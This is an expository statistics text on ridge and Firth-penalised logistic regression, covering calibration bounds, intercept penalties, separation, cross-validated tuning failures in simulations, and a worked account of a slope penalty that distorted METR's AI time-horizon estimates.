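An earlier theorem by Błasiok and colleagues implies that if the smooth calibration error is large, some smooth adjustment of the predictions after the fit would noticeably reduce the squared error. Suppose the family of models being searched already contains every adjusted version of every model in it. The fitting procedure could then have picked the adjusted model, and only the penalty could have prevented that. Fujisawa and Futami scale the models so that the penalty never exceeds its coefficient, κ. They conclude that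 the smooth calibration error on the training data is at most √(κ + e), where e is the amount by which the software misses the true optimum.

For new data the bound gains two more terms. One depends on how flexible the family of models is, and the other on chance. In the version for log loss, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smooth calibration error is at most

√(κG² + e/2) + 6R + √(log(1/δ)/(2n))

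G is an upper limit on the size of the logit function, and R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the family can fit random noise. Their κ multiplies a squared norm without the factor of one half, and they average the loss over cases, so κ corresponds to λ/(2n) on the scale used here.

The condition that the family contains all its own adjusted versions is hard to meet. Fujisawa and Futami study kernel logistic regression, which replaces the weighted sum of features with a flexible curve built from similarities between cases. They prove that the condition holds for one similarity function, the Laplace kernel, when there is a single feature. It fails for the Laplace kernel with two or more features and for the popular Gaussian kernel. In those cases they prove a weaker bound, which shrinks like n to the power −1/4 instead of −1/2 and requires that the kernel can approximate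 any continuous function.

Ordinary logistic regression meets neither requirement. A nonlinear transformation of a linear logit is outside the family, and a linear function cannot approximate an arbitrary one. The theorem therefore does not cover the models in most medical papers. It fits better with recalibration, where an analyst learns a correction to an existing model's output, using that output as the only feature.

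Even where the conditions hold, the guarantee is loose in small samples. For the Laplace kernel with one feature, the first two terms of a version of the bound that assumes perfect optimisation are √κ + 30/√(nκ). With fewer than 14,400 cases, these terms add up to more than 1 even at the best choice of κ, while the error itself can't exceed 1.

Rarity causes a further problem because the smooth calibration error is measured in absolute probability. At a 1% base rate, a forecast of zero for everyone has an error of only 0.01. The over-shrunk model with λ = 10, which predicted 2.4% for cases with a true risk of 4.4%, has an error below 0.0001. Its predictions are so close together that no slowly varying h can separate those that are too low from those that are too high. For a rare event, a small smooth calibration error is therefore weak evidence that the higher-risk cases have sensible forecasts.

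In Fujisawa and Futami's experiments on simulated data with one feature, the error first fell as the penalty increased and then rose, as the bound suggests it might. For kernel logistic regression, it then dropped towards zero at extremely large penalties, where the model predicted the overall event rate for everyone. They call that model uninformative but perfectly calibrated.

### Penalising the intercept

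So far the intercept has been free to keep the mean prediction at the event rate. If the penalty covers the intercept too, its score equation changes from Σ(yᵢ − πᵢ) = 0 to

Σ(yᵢ − πᵢ) = λβ₀

When the event is rare, the intercept β₀ is well below zero, so the predicted number of events exceeds the observed number by λ|β₀|.

The simplest case is a model with no features, one event in 100 cases and λ = 1. Maximum likelihood gives an event probability of 1%, a logit of −4.6. The penalised intercept is −3.14, which gives a probability of 4.1%. The model therefore predicts 4.14 events where the data had one, and the surplus of 3.14 equals λ times the absolute value of the intercept. With λ = 10, the predicted probability rises to 17%.

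The error shrinks as the sample grows. At the same 1% event rate and λ = 1, ten events in 1,000 cases give a prediction of 1.42%, and 100 events in 10,000 give 1.05%. The surplus is between three and five events each time, which is large relative to one observed event but small relative to 100. At a base rate of 50% the logit is zero and there is no error, so someone who tests the software only on balanced data would never notice it.

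A very strong penalty on the intercept pulls the predictions toward one half instead of the base rate. Since the true risk is 1%, the model then overestimates risk for nearly everyone. Checking average calibration reveals this immediately, even on the training data.

The liblinear solver in scikit-learn penalises the intercept because it fits the intercept as the coefficient of an artificial constant feature, whose value the user can set with intercept_scaling. Raising that value from its default of 1 to 10 divides the penalty on the intercept by 100, and in the example of one event in 100 cases it lowers the prediction from 4.1% to 1.05%. Users of the default solver, lbfgs, can create the same problem if they add a column of ones to the features and turn off the built-in intercept, because the solver then penalises that column's coefficient too.

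### A forgotten penalty in measurements of AI

Penalizing only the slope can also cause errors when the goal is to estimate a point on the fitted curve. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found such a case in its own work in March 2026. METR is best known for estimating the time horizons of AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

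METR's suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which take a human between one second and more than 20 hours. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic regression of success on the logarithm of task length:

logit of success = β(log h − log t)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β is how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β separately for each AI model. The 80% time horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so it depends on β as well as h.

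Until 3 March 2026, METR's code maximised C times the weighted log-likelihood, minus β², with C = 10, which corresponds to λ = 0.2. The penalty applied to the slope but not the intercept. METR had not intended it to affect the results, and calls it a mistake. Removing it lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more.

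**Why a flatter curve moves the horizon.** Because the intercept is free, the predicted number of successes still equals the observed number after the penalty flattens the curve. The flatter curve must therefore cross the steeper one. For a small change in slope, they cross at the average log task length, where each task's weight includes π(1 − π), so tasks with uncertain outcomes count most. If c is the task length at that crossing point and η is the model's logit there, then

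log h = log c + η/β

An AI model that solves most of the suite has its 50% horizon near the longest tasks, with few tasks beyond it. The crossing point is at shorter tasks, where the model succeeds more often than not, so η is positive and dividing it by a smaller β lengthens the horizon. For a model that fails most tasks, the crossing point is at tasks longer than the horizon, so η is negative and a smaller β shortens the horizon. If η is zero, the horizon does not change.

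The table shows what happens to three invented models when the slope falls by a tenth, from 0.6 to 0.54. A slope of about 0.6 is realistic because METR's corrected estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply that value.

| Success at the crossing point | 50% horizon, slope 0.6 | 50% horizon, slope 0.54 | 80% horizon, slope 0.6 | 80% horizon, slope 0.54 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% at 3 hours | 12.3 hours | 14.4 hours | 73 minutes | 66 minutes |
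| 50% at 1 hour | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 30% at 15 minutes | 3.7 minutes | 3.1 minutes | 22 seconds | 14 seconds |

The pattern matches what METR reported. The strong model's 50% horizon is 17% too long, so correcting it would lower it by 15%. All three 80% horizons are too short, and the weak model's has the largest error because it is furthest from the crossing point. Since the penalty lengthened the horizons of strong recent models and shortened those of weak early ones, it also made progress over time look slightly faster than it was.

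Even a small λ can matter in a penalised fit, because its effect depends on the total weight of the data. Dividing every case's weight by 100 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 100, whereas in an unpenalised fit it changes nothing. METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that a large group of similar tasks does not dominate. With 228 tasks in 79 families, these weights sum to at most 134. For a slope near 0.6 and tasks lasting from a second to 30 hours, each unit of weight adds roughly 1 unit of information about the slope, so λ = 0.2 would shrink the slope by well under 1%. If the code first rescales the weights to sum to 1, the same λ shrinks the slope by roughly 10 to 20%. METR writes its objective only up to a constant factor, which leaves the scale of the weights unstated, but a correction as large as 20% suggests that the total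 weight was small.

Repeated attempts at the same task could add weight to the data without adding much information. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that an AI model got the same result on every attempt at a task in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent given the fitted curve. Counting eight attempts at a task as eight independent observations would make any given penalty weaker, relative to the data, than it should be.

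METR kept the penalty in the code for convenience but raised C to 100,000, so it has no practical effect. The correction was small compared with the sampling error. Before the correction, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval reflects the variation from drawing different tasks and attempts, but not the effect of a penalty that pushes the estimates for all strong models in the same direction.

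**Other causes of a flat slope.** METR's slope was still distorted after it removed the penalty. AI models occasionally fail tasks that take a human a few seconds. A steep logistic curve gives these failures a tiny probability, which greatly lowers the likelihood, so the fitted curve is flatter. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

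METR also tried shrinking each AI model's slope towards the average slope of all the AI models. This makes more sense than pulling β towards zero, which amounts to a prior belief that task length has no bearing on success. METR considered that prior poorly motivated. It tested shrinkage towards the average by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. Predictions kept improving as the shrinkage became stronger, and they were best in the limit, where every AI model has the same slope. This version beat all of METR's alternatives on both squared error and log loss. The noise in estimating separate slopes apparently outweighed any real differences between the AI models.

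The shared slope changes recent estimates more than the original mistake did. For Opus 4.6, METR's adjusted figures imply a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours from a separate fit, and an 80% horizon of roughly an hour and a half, compared with 70 minutes. Two sensible ways of handling one coefficient give 50% horizons that differ by around 30%, because there were few tasks near or beyond the model's horizon from which to estimate the slope.

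Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI models and 228 tasks, holding out whole families of tasks as METR had. They scored the forecasts using four scoring rules and three weightings of the tasks, and the shared slope beat separate slopes in 11 of the 12 combinations. They then improved the forecasts further by replacing the straight line between log task length and difficulty with a shared curve. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI models, a pattern that a straight line can't capture whether or not its slope is penalised.

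METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a separate logistic curve to each AI agent as the standard method. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI capabilities relevant to R&D are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks directly remedy the weakness that the penalty exposed, because they give strong models more failures from which to estimate the slope.

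## Why can an L2-penalised fit still give extreme probabilities?

An L2 penalty limits the slopes but not the logits built from them. Small slopes can still produce a logit far from zero if the features take large values or if many slopes push a case in the same direction. The slopes can also be large when the data are separated and λ is very small, because the penalty then shrinks them very little.

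### A small λ on separated data

Under separation, any λ above zero makes the slope finite, but it may still be far too large. Šinkovec and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated sample of 100 cases and one 0/1 feature. None of the 20 cases with x = 0 had the event, while 9 of the 80 cases with x = 1 did. The true risks were 4.5% and 11.4%, so the true slope was 1.

After standardising the feature, which has a standard deviation of 0.4, the score equation for the slope becomes

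20π₀ = 0.16λβ

Here π₀ is the predicted risk for cases with x = 0, and β is the slope on the original 0/1 scale. The left side is the number of events the model predicts in a group that had none. The right side is the pull of the penalty, so a tiny λ allows only a tiny risk. Solving the equation for several values of λ gives:

| λ | Slope | Predicted risk for x = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 8.3% |
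| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.30% |
| 0.001 | 7.6 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 0.000001 | 13.9 | 1 in 8.9 million |

Once λ is below 0.1, each further tenfold cut adds about 2 to the slope and divides the predicted risk by seven or eight. Twenty cases without an event are too few to distinguish between the predicted risks in the last three rows, so a forecast from any of those rows depends almost entirely on λ.

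### Feature scales that escape the penalty

Multiplying a feature's values by 100 divides the slope required for the same predictions by 100 and the squared slope by 10,000, so the same λ has the effect of one 10,000 times smaller. Suppose the sample above is fitted with λ = 1 and without standardising. If the feature is coded as 0 or 1, the predicted risk at x = 0 is 4.4%, which is almost exactly right. If the same feature is recorded as a percentage, 0 or 100, the predicted risk at x = 0 is 0.004%.

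Standardising removes this dependence on units but, as in the table of 105 people, weakens the penalty on rare 0/1 features. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients carry a marker and none of them had the event, while 50 of the other 990 did. With λ = 1 and the marker coded 0/1, ridge predicts a risk of 3.6% for carriers. After standardising, it predicts 0.29%. The marker has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so standardising puts carriers and non-carriers about ten units apart and makes the penalty on the difference in their log-odds about 100 times weaker. The evidence for such a low risk is poor, since ten carriers with a true risk of 5% would have no events 60% of the time. Rare features are also the most likely to have an empty cell, so standardising weakens the penalty where separation is most common.

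*Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation* (Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a convention proposed by Andrew Gelman and coauthors that avoids this. It centres every feature, scales continuous features to a standard deviation of one half and leaves 0/1 features with a range of 1. In the marker example, this keeps the prediction at 3.6%. Firth's correction doesn't need a scaling convention, because rescaling the features does not change its predictions.

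Rescaling of this kind does not remove outliers. If a skewed laboratory measurement has a standardised slope of only 0.5, a value ten standard deviations from the mean still shifts a patient's logit by 5, which changes the odds by a factor of about 150.

### Many small slopes

A model with 100 standardised features, each with a slope of 0.1, has the same L2 penalty as a model with a single slope of 1, because the squared slopes sum to 1 in both. If the features are uncorrelated, the logits have a standard deviation of 1 across cases. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 7.1. With these correlated features and an average logit of −4.6 (a risk of 1%), a case one standard deviation below the average logit has a predicted risk of about 1 in 120,000.

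Duplicated features are the simplest example of the same effect. If ten copies of a feature share a slope of 1 equally, each has a slope of 0.1, and the sum of squares falls from 1 to 0.1. The penalty on the same total slope is therefore ten times weaker, although the copies add no information.

Uncorrelated features can also add up, at least for the cases used in fitting. The cheapest way to move one case's logit by an amount L is to make the slopes proportional to that case's feature values. The charge is then

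λL² / (2Σxₖ²)

With standardised features, Σxₖ² for a typical case roughly equals the number of features. Moving that case's logit by 10 therefore adds about 50λ to the penalty with one feature and 0.5λ with a hundred. This may help explain why, in Chang's health-insurance samples, the largest ridge logits were about 5 with six features and about 12 after adding their squares and products.

### Why cross-validation picks the smallest or the largest λ

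Analysts usually choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model without some of the cases, predict the outcomes of those cases, and repeat until they have predicted every case. They then keep the λ with the lowest deviance, which is −2 times the log-likelihood of the held-out outcomes. Šinkovec and colleagues held out one case at a time and tried 200 values of λ between 10⁻⁶ and 100. In the separated sample, the smallest of these values had the lowest deviance, and using it gave the slope of 13.94 and the forecast of 1 in 8.9 million.

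The next table shows why, by splitting the held-out deviance according to the type of case.

| Held-out cases, separated sample | λ = 10⁻⁶ | λ = 2 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 non-events with x = 0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 71 non-events with x = 1 | 17.2 | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| 9 events with x = 1 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 45.0 |
| Total | 58.4 | 59.5 | 62.3 |

When one of the 20 cases with x = 0 is held out, the other 19 still have no events. The almost unpenalised model therefore predicts a risk near zero for the held-out case, which has no event, so the deviance is near zero. Any shrinkage raises this prediction towards the overall event rate and worsens the deviance. In the group with x = 1, shrinkage lowers the predicted risk, which improves the deviance for the 71 non-events but worsens it by at least as much for the 9 events. Cross-validation therefore favours as little shrinkage as possible. It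 could have detected the danger of a near-zero prediction only if the x = 0 group had contained an event to hold out.

The result reverses if one of the 20 cases with x = 0 has the event. The samples now overlap, and maximum likelihood does very well, with predicted risks of 5% and 11.3% against true risks of 4.5% and 11.4%. Cross-validation nevertheless picks the largest λ on offer, 100. The slope falls to 0.06 and the predictions to 9.6% and 10.1%, so the model hardly distinguishes the groups. (Rounding explains why one column does not add up exactly.)

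| Held-out cases, overlapping sample | λ = 10⁻⁶ | λ = 2 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 event with x = 0 | 31.9 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
| 19 non-events with x = 0 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 71 non-events with x = 1 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 15.3 |
| 9 events with x = 1 | 41.2 | 41.6 | 43.0 |
| Total | 92.4 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

Holding out the single event with x = 0 leaves 19 cases with x = 0 and no events among them, so the remaining data are separated. The almost unpenalised model then predicts a risk of about 1 in 8.5 million for the held-out case, which adds 31.9 to the deviance. For the other 99 cases together, the deviance is lower with the smallest λ (60.5) than with λ = 100 (62.2), but the held-out case more than cancels this advantage. This happens because cross-validation tests a model fitted without that case. The final model is fitted to all the data, which are not separated.

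These two samples are typical. Šinkovec and colleagues generated 500 such samples, and cross-validation chose the smallest λ in 42% of them and the largest in 38%. A group of 20 with a true risk of 4.5% has no events 40% of the time and exactly one event 38% of the time. The close match suggests that the chosen λ depended mostly on whether the small group had no events or one.

They then measured the calibration slope of each fit on 10,000 new cases. They compared cross-validated ridge with ridge with λ fixed in advance at 2, and with FLIC, a version of Firth's correction with an adjusted intercept.

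| Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, cross-validated λ | 0.07 | 0.07 | 18.4 |
| Ridge, λ = 2 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 1.60 |
| FLIC | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1.77 |

With a single feature, the calibration slope is roughly the true slope divided by the fitted slope. The true slope is 1, so a fitted slope of 14 gives a calibration slope of 0.07, and a fitted slope of 0.054 gives 18.4. The quartiles for cross-validated ridge therefore correspond to the two failures above. The other two methods also vary considerably, as expected with about ten events, but their typical errors are far smaller.

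### Chosen and best λ move in opposite directions

A model with a single 0/1 feature is an extreme case, so Šinkovec and colleagues also ran a larger simulation. It had 88 scenarios, with 1,000 data sets per scenario and 100 to 1,000 cases per data set. The base rate was 10% or 25%. The models had 2, 5 or 10 features with real effects, which were of mixed types and partly correlated. Half the scenarios also included five features with no effect. The share of data sets that were separated ranged from 0% to 85% across scenarios.

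Because they knew the true risks, they could also calculate the best λ for each data set. They call the resulting fits oracles. The prediction oracle uses the λ that gives predicted probabilities closest to the true ones, and the explanation oracle uses the λ that gives the most accurate slope for one chosen feature. No analyst could use either oracle in practice, but the oracles show how well ridge could do with the best λ.

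The best λ varied considerably between data sets, so the chosen λ could reasonably vary too, but the two were mostly negatively correlated. If the slopes in a sample are too large by chance, the features tend to look highly predictive in the held-out cases too, because they come from the same sample. Cross-validation then chooses a small λ, although this sample needs the most shrinkage. If the slopes are too small, cross-validation shrinks them further. Hans van Houwelingen had described this pattern in 2001.

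The preprint's supplement gives calibration slopes for each of the original 72 scenarios. The table below shows the median slopes, with 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets, for a 10% base rate and five features, all with real effects.

| Effects | Cases | Prediction oracle | Cross-validated λ | λ = 2 | FLIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | 1.1 (0.3–1.7) | 1.2 (0.1–10.6) | 0.5 (0.1–1.0) | 0.4 (0–0.9) |
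| Moderate | 250 | 1.1 (0.8–1.5) | 1.1 (0.1–6.3) | 0.7 (0.4–1.2) | 0.6 (0.4–1.2) |
| Moderate | 500 | 1.2 (0.9–1.5) | 1.2 (0.7–2.8) | 0.9 (0.6–1.3) | 0.8 (0.6–1.3) |
| Strong | 100 | 1.1 (0.6–1.6) | 1.1 (0.4–15.4) | 0.9 (0.5–1.5) | 0.7 (0.3–1.4) |
| Strong | 250 | 1.1 (0.8–1.4) | 0.9 (0.4–2.1) | 1.0 (0.7–1.5) | 0.9 (0.6–1.4) |
| Strong | 500 | 1.0 (0.8–1.2) | 0.9 (0.5–1.4) | 0.9 (0.7–1.2) | 0.9 (0.7–1.2) |

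Cross-validation gave an excellent median calibration slope, even with ten events, but with 100 cases and moderate effects the slope ranged from 0.1 to 10.6. Slopes for the fixed λ and FLIC varied less, but in that scenario both methods were consistently overconfident, with median slopes of 0.5 and 0.4. A λ of 2 was too small for such weak effects, and Šinkovec and colleagues suggest a stronger penalty when an analyst expects weak effects or many irrelevant features.

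More data sometimes made the slope estimates from cross-validated ridge worse. In the strong-effects scenarios of the table, one feature had a true slope of 2.08. Šinkovec and colleagues report that the root mean squared error of its estimate rose from 1.5 with 100 cases to 5.3 with 500 under cross-validation, but fell from 1.07 to 0.62 with λ = 2. This is probably because a slope shrunk to zero is wrong by only 2.08, while a tiny λ on separated data can produce a slope above 10. With 500 cases, 41% of these data sets were still separated.

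The problem is much milder with more events. When the same researchers fitted models with nine risk factors for dependence in daily activities to data from 275 Slovenian patients, 60 of whom had the outcome, all their methods had calibration slopes between 0.87 and 1.16.

### Other simulations find the same pattern

*Regression shrinkage methods for clinical prediction models do not guarantee improved performance* (Van Calster, van Smeden and colleagues, 2020) used normally distributed features, so empty cells could not have caused its results. It simulated 60 scenarios with 3 to 50 events per variable and a base rate of 10% or 50%, drew 1,000 data sets for each, and tested every model on a million new cases. Shrinkage brought the calibration slope closer to 1 on average. But with most methods the slope varied more than under maximum likelihood, and the shrinkage applied was usually negatively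 correlated with the shrinkage needed. Firth's correction was the exception. It reduced the variability and its correlation was positive, though it shrank the slopes only a little.

To combine bias and variability, they took the logarithm of each calibration slope and calculated its root mean squared distance from zero, the value for a perfect slope. A distance of 0.69 corresponds to a slope that is wrong by a factor of two. These are the results for one set of scenarios with five features and a 50% base rate:

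| Events per variable | Maximum likelihood | Ridge, cross-validated λ | Firth's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 2.23 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In these scenarios, cross-validated ridge did worse than no penalty at 3 and 5 events per variable, although textbooks recommend it for such cases. It did slightly better than no penalty at 10 or more, where there was less room for improvement. Ridge did better when the features were correlated, so the table does not give a general ranking.

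Van Calster and colleagues also describe a real model for diagnosing ovarian cancer. Its developers chose 12 predictors from more than 40 candidates, using 754 patients, of whom 191 had a malignant tumour. The calibration slope on 312 other patients was 1.09, although so much selection would be expected to make the model overconfident. Multiplying all the coefficients by 0.89, the factor given by a standard formula, would have moved the slope to 1.22, further from the ideal of 1. The validation sample was small, so chance may explain much of this result.

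In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) studied how precisely a sample can determine the right amount of shrinkage. They simulated 500 data sets at each of ten sample sizes from 100 to 1,000, with 20 features and a 50% base rate. The chosen λ varied most in the smallest samples, where some methods gave calibration slopes from about 0 to 5. In the largest samples, the slopes were mostly between about 0.8 and 1.2.

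They found the same uncertainty in a linear model for blood pressure, where a single factor shrinks all the slopes. They estimated the best factor by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to samples drawn with replacement from the data. With 262 patients, the estimate was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With 50 of those patients, the estimate was 0.78, meaning more shrinkage was needed, but the interval was almost twice as wide, from 0.43 to 1.21.

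### Better on average

All these studies found that tuned shrinkage was an improvement on average. In the simulation by Šinkovec and colleagues with moderate effects, five features and 100 cases, the root mean squared error of the predictions was 0.057 for cross-validated ridge, 0.063 for λ = 2 and 0.071 for FLIC. Cross-validation also handled irrelevant features best, because it could select a larger λ when they were present. Someone who develops hundreds of models and cares about their total squared error might reasonably prefer cross-validated ridge.

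The median calibration slope can be near 1 even when the slopes in individual data sets are far below or far above 1, and an analyst has only one data set. Squared error also increases very little for the worst forecasts. Predicting a risk of 1 in 8.9 million for a group with a true risk of 4.5% adds only 0.002 per case, even though the forecast is too low by a factor of 400,000.

Larger samples reduce the disagreement but do not end it. In *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations*, Martin, Riley and colleagues (2021) simulated data sets that met modern sample-size criteria, with base rates of 20% and 50%. The average calibration slope was close to 1 for every method. Penalisation reduced overfitting a little further but made performance more variable. They still recommend penalisation for samples of this size, provided the developers also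 use bootstrapping to check how much λ and the model's performance vary.

### Proposed repairs

Tenfold cross-validation splits the cases at random, so λ varies slightly from one run to the next. Some analysts therefore repeat the split and take the median λ. This removes the variation caused by the split, but λ still depends on the sample. Leave-one-out cross-validation has no random split, and it still failed on both 100-case samples. In the scenario with 100 cases and moderate effects, Šinkovec and colleagues found that repeating tenfold cross-validation 50 times did not change the range of calibration slopes, which stayed at 0.1 to 10.6.

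**Bootstrap tuning.** Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2024), in *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning*, attribute part of the problem to small training sets. With 900 cases, tenfold cross-validation fits each model to 810. A smaller sample needs more shrinkage, so the chosen λ is too large for the full data. Their modified method draws 1,000 cases with replacement from the 900 before cross-validating, so each training set has 900. It repeats this 100 times and picks the λ with the lowest average deviance. A simpler version, which fits the model to bootstrap samples and tests it on the original data, gave almost identical results.

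Their main scenario had a 50% base rate, 12 features and the recommended 900 cases. About 65% of ridge models tuned in this way had a calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, compared with 46% of maximum likelihood models. With 680 cases, the figures were 53% and 35%, and the modified method brought the slope closer to 1 than maximum likelihood did in 69% of data sets. The results were similar at a 10% base rate and in data on heart valve surgery, where 7% of patients died in hospital.

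This evidence comes from samples with far more events than the 100-case examples. Pavlou and colleagues advise against using their method on separated data, because it shrinks less than ordinary cross-validation, which already shrinks too little on such data. They recommend Firth's correction instead. Riley and colleagues tested a related method, which takes the median λ from cross-validation on 200 bootstrap samples. It made λ less variable, but they still advise against relying on penalisation to make up for a small sample.

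**Tuning for accurate slopes.** Under separation, λ = 0 can give perfect held-out predictions, so any criterion based on prediction error may choose it. Šinkovec and colleagues (2020) instead choose the λ that minimises an estimate of the mean squared error of the slopes. This error depends on the unknown true slopes, so they substitute the estimates from Firth's correction, which are finite even under separation. They prove that the resulting λ is always above zero. To make it more stable, they calculate it on many bootstrap samples and take the mean.

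The earlier formula for mean squared error implies that the best λ for a single standardised feature is about one over the squared true slope. In the separated sample of 100 cases, Firth's correction gives a slope of 1.7 on the 0/1 scale, or 0.68 after standardising. Without the bootstrap step, λ would be about 1/0.68² = 2.2, and the predicted risk for x = 0 would be about 2.6% instead of 1 in 8.9 million. In the overlapping sample, Firth's slope is 0.55, or 0.22 after standardising, which gives a λ of about 21 and predictions of 8.6% and 10.4%. That is still too much shrinkage, though less than cross-validation applied.

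In simulations with a 10% base rate and 80 to 500 cases, this method could estimate slopes more accurately than Firth's correction when the data were sparse and many features were correlated. However, the criterion targets the slopes, and the best λ for estimating them may not be the best for prediction. In the 2021 simulation, the oracle λ for prediction was generally larger than the oracle λ for explanation.

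## How does Firth's correction work, and what does it do to predictions?

Firth's correction is a penalty of fixed strength, so the analyst has no λ to choose. David Firth proposed it in 1993 to reduce the bias of maximum likelihood coefficients in small samples, and it also keeps the estimates finite under separation. However, it also moves predicted probabilities towards one half, which makes them too high on average when the event is rare. Two modifications, FLIC and FLAC, remove that excess.

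### Removing the leading bias

The bias of a maximum likelihood coefficient is a sum of terms proportional to 1/n, 1/n² and so on, where n is the sample size, so the first term usually dominates. One remedy is to estimate this term and subtract it from the fitted coefficient. *A comprehensive review of bias reduction methods for logistic regression* (Stolte, Herbrandt and Ligges, 2024) reports that this tends to overcorrect in very small samples. It also requires a finite estimate, which does not exist under separation.

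Firth instead changed the equation that the estimate solves. Maximum likelihood sets the score, the derivative of the log-likelihood, to zero. The score averages zero at the true coefficient, but it is a curved function of the coefficient, so the estimate that sets it to zero is biased. Near that estimate, the score falls by the Fisher information I for each unit increase in the coefficient. Subtracting I times the bias from the score therefore shifts the estimate back by about the size of the bias.

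A model with only an intercept shows the result. With k events in n cases, the score is k − nπ and the information is nπ(1 − π). The leading bias is King and Zeng's expression from earlier, (π − ½)/(nπ(1 − π)), so the information times the bias is simply π − ½. The new equation is

k − nπ − (π − ½) = 0

and its solution is

π = (k + ½)/(n + 1)

One event in 100 cases gives 1.49% instead of 1%, and no events in 100 gives 0.50% instead of zero.

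Suppose the true risk is 5%, which is a logit of −2.944, and the sample has 100 observations. Firth's estimate of the logit averages −2.947 over all possible samples, so it has almost no bias. King and Zeng's formula gives a bias of −0.095 for maximum likelihood. Strictly, the maximum likelihood estimate averages minus infinity, because 0.6% of samples have no events and the estimate is minus infinity in each of them.

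Firth's estimate is less biased than maximum likelihood for the logit but more biased for the probability. The maximum likelihood estimate of the probability is the observed proportion, which averages exactly 5%, the true value, while Firth's estimate averages 5.45%. Firth's correction is designed to reduce bias in the coefficients, and because the logistic curve is not a straight line, an estimate that is right on average for the logit is generally wrong on average for the probability.

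Stolte and colleagues also describe a method by Kenne Pagui, Salvan and Sartori that reduces median bias instead of mean bias. Its estimate of a coefficient is too high about as often as it is too low. In the intercept-only model, the estimated probability has the same property, because the probability increases with the logit. However, nobody has shown in general that the method's equations have a solution under separation.

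### The penalty and the pseudo-cases

With several coefficients, Firth's method maximises

ℓ(β) + ½ log |X′WX|

where X′WX is the Fisher information matrix and the bars denote its determinant, a single number that is large when the data determine all the coefficients well. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the modified score equations:

Σ (yᵢ − πᵢ + hᵢ(½ − πᵢ)) xᵢₖ = 0

Here hᵢ is the leverage of case i, which is its weight πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) multiplied by the approximate variance of its fitted logit. Leverages lie between 0 and 1, and they sum to p + 1 in a model with p features and an intercept.

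The extra term is the derivative of the penalty with respect to βₖ. As βₖ increases, the logarithm of case i's weight changes at a rate of (1 − 2πᵢ)xᵢₖ. The log determinant changes at a rate of hᵢ with respect to that logarithm. The penalty is half the log determinant, so case i contributes half the product of these rates, hᵢ(½ − πᵢ)xᵢₖ, to the extra term.

In Bayesian terms, the penalty is the logarithm of Jeffreys' prior, and Firth's estimate is the mode of the posterior distribution. Some statisticians object to this prior because it depends on the features in the sample. Kosmidis and Firth point out that Jeffreys' prior is equivalent to bias reduction only for the logistic curve. With alternatives such as the probit curve, the same penalty still gives finite estimates but is no longer Firth's bias correction.

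The extra term can be split in two:

hᵢ(½ − πᵢ) = (hᵢ/2)(1 − πᵢ) + (hᵢ/2)(0 − πᵢ)

Each part has the form of an outcome minus a prediction, so the equations are those of ordinary maximum likelihood on a larger data set. In this data set, each original case is joined by two pseudo-cases with the same features, one an event and one a non-event, each with weight hᵢ/2. Because the leverages depend on the fitted probabilities, the software fits the model, recalculates the weights and refits until the estimates converge.

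If the model gives every group of cases its own probability, the leverages in each group sum to 1, so Firth's method adds half an event and half a non-event to each group. In the table of 105 people from Puhr and colleagues, the 5 events among 100 people become 5.5 among 101, and the 1 event among 5 people becomes 1.5 among 6. The predicted risk in the second group rises from 20% to 25%.

Adding one half to the counts is older than Firth's paper. According to Stolte and colleagues, Anscombe proposed it in 1956, and Cox later proved that one half is the constant that removes the leading term of the bias. Firth's method extends the idea to models with continuous features, which have no grouped counts to add to.

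### Why the estimates stay finite

The next table adds Firth's penalty to the log-likelihoods given earlier for UCLA's eight completely separated cases, again holding the predicted probability at one half when x = 4.

| Slope | Log-likelihood | ½ log determinant | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.55 | 1.93 | −3.62 |
| 1 | −1.25 | 0.23 | −1.02 |
| 2 | −0.42 | −0.93 | −1.35 |
| 5 | −0.02 | −3.96 | −3.98 |
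| 10 | −0.0001 | −8.96 | −8.96 |

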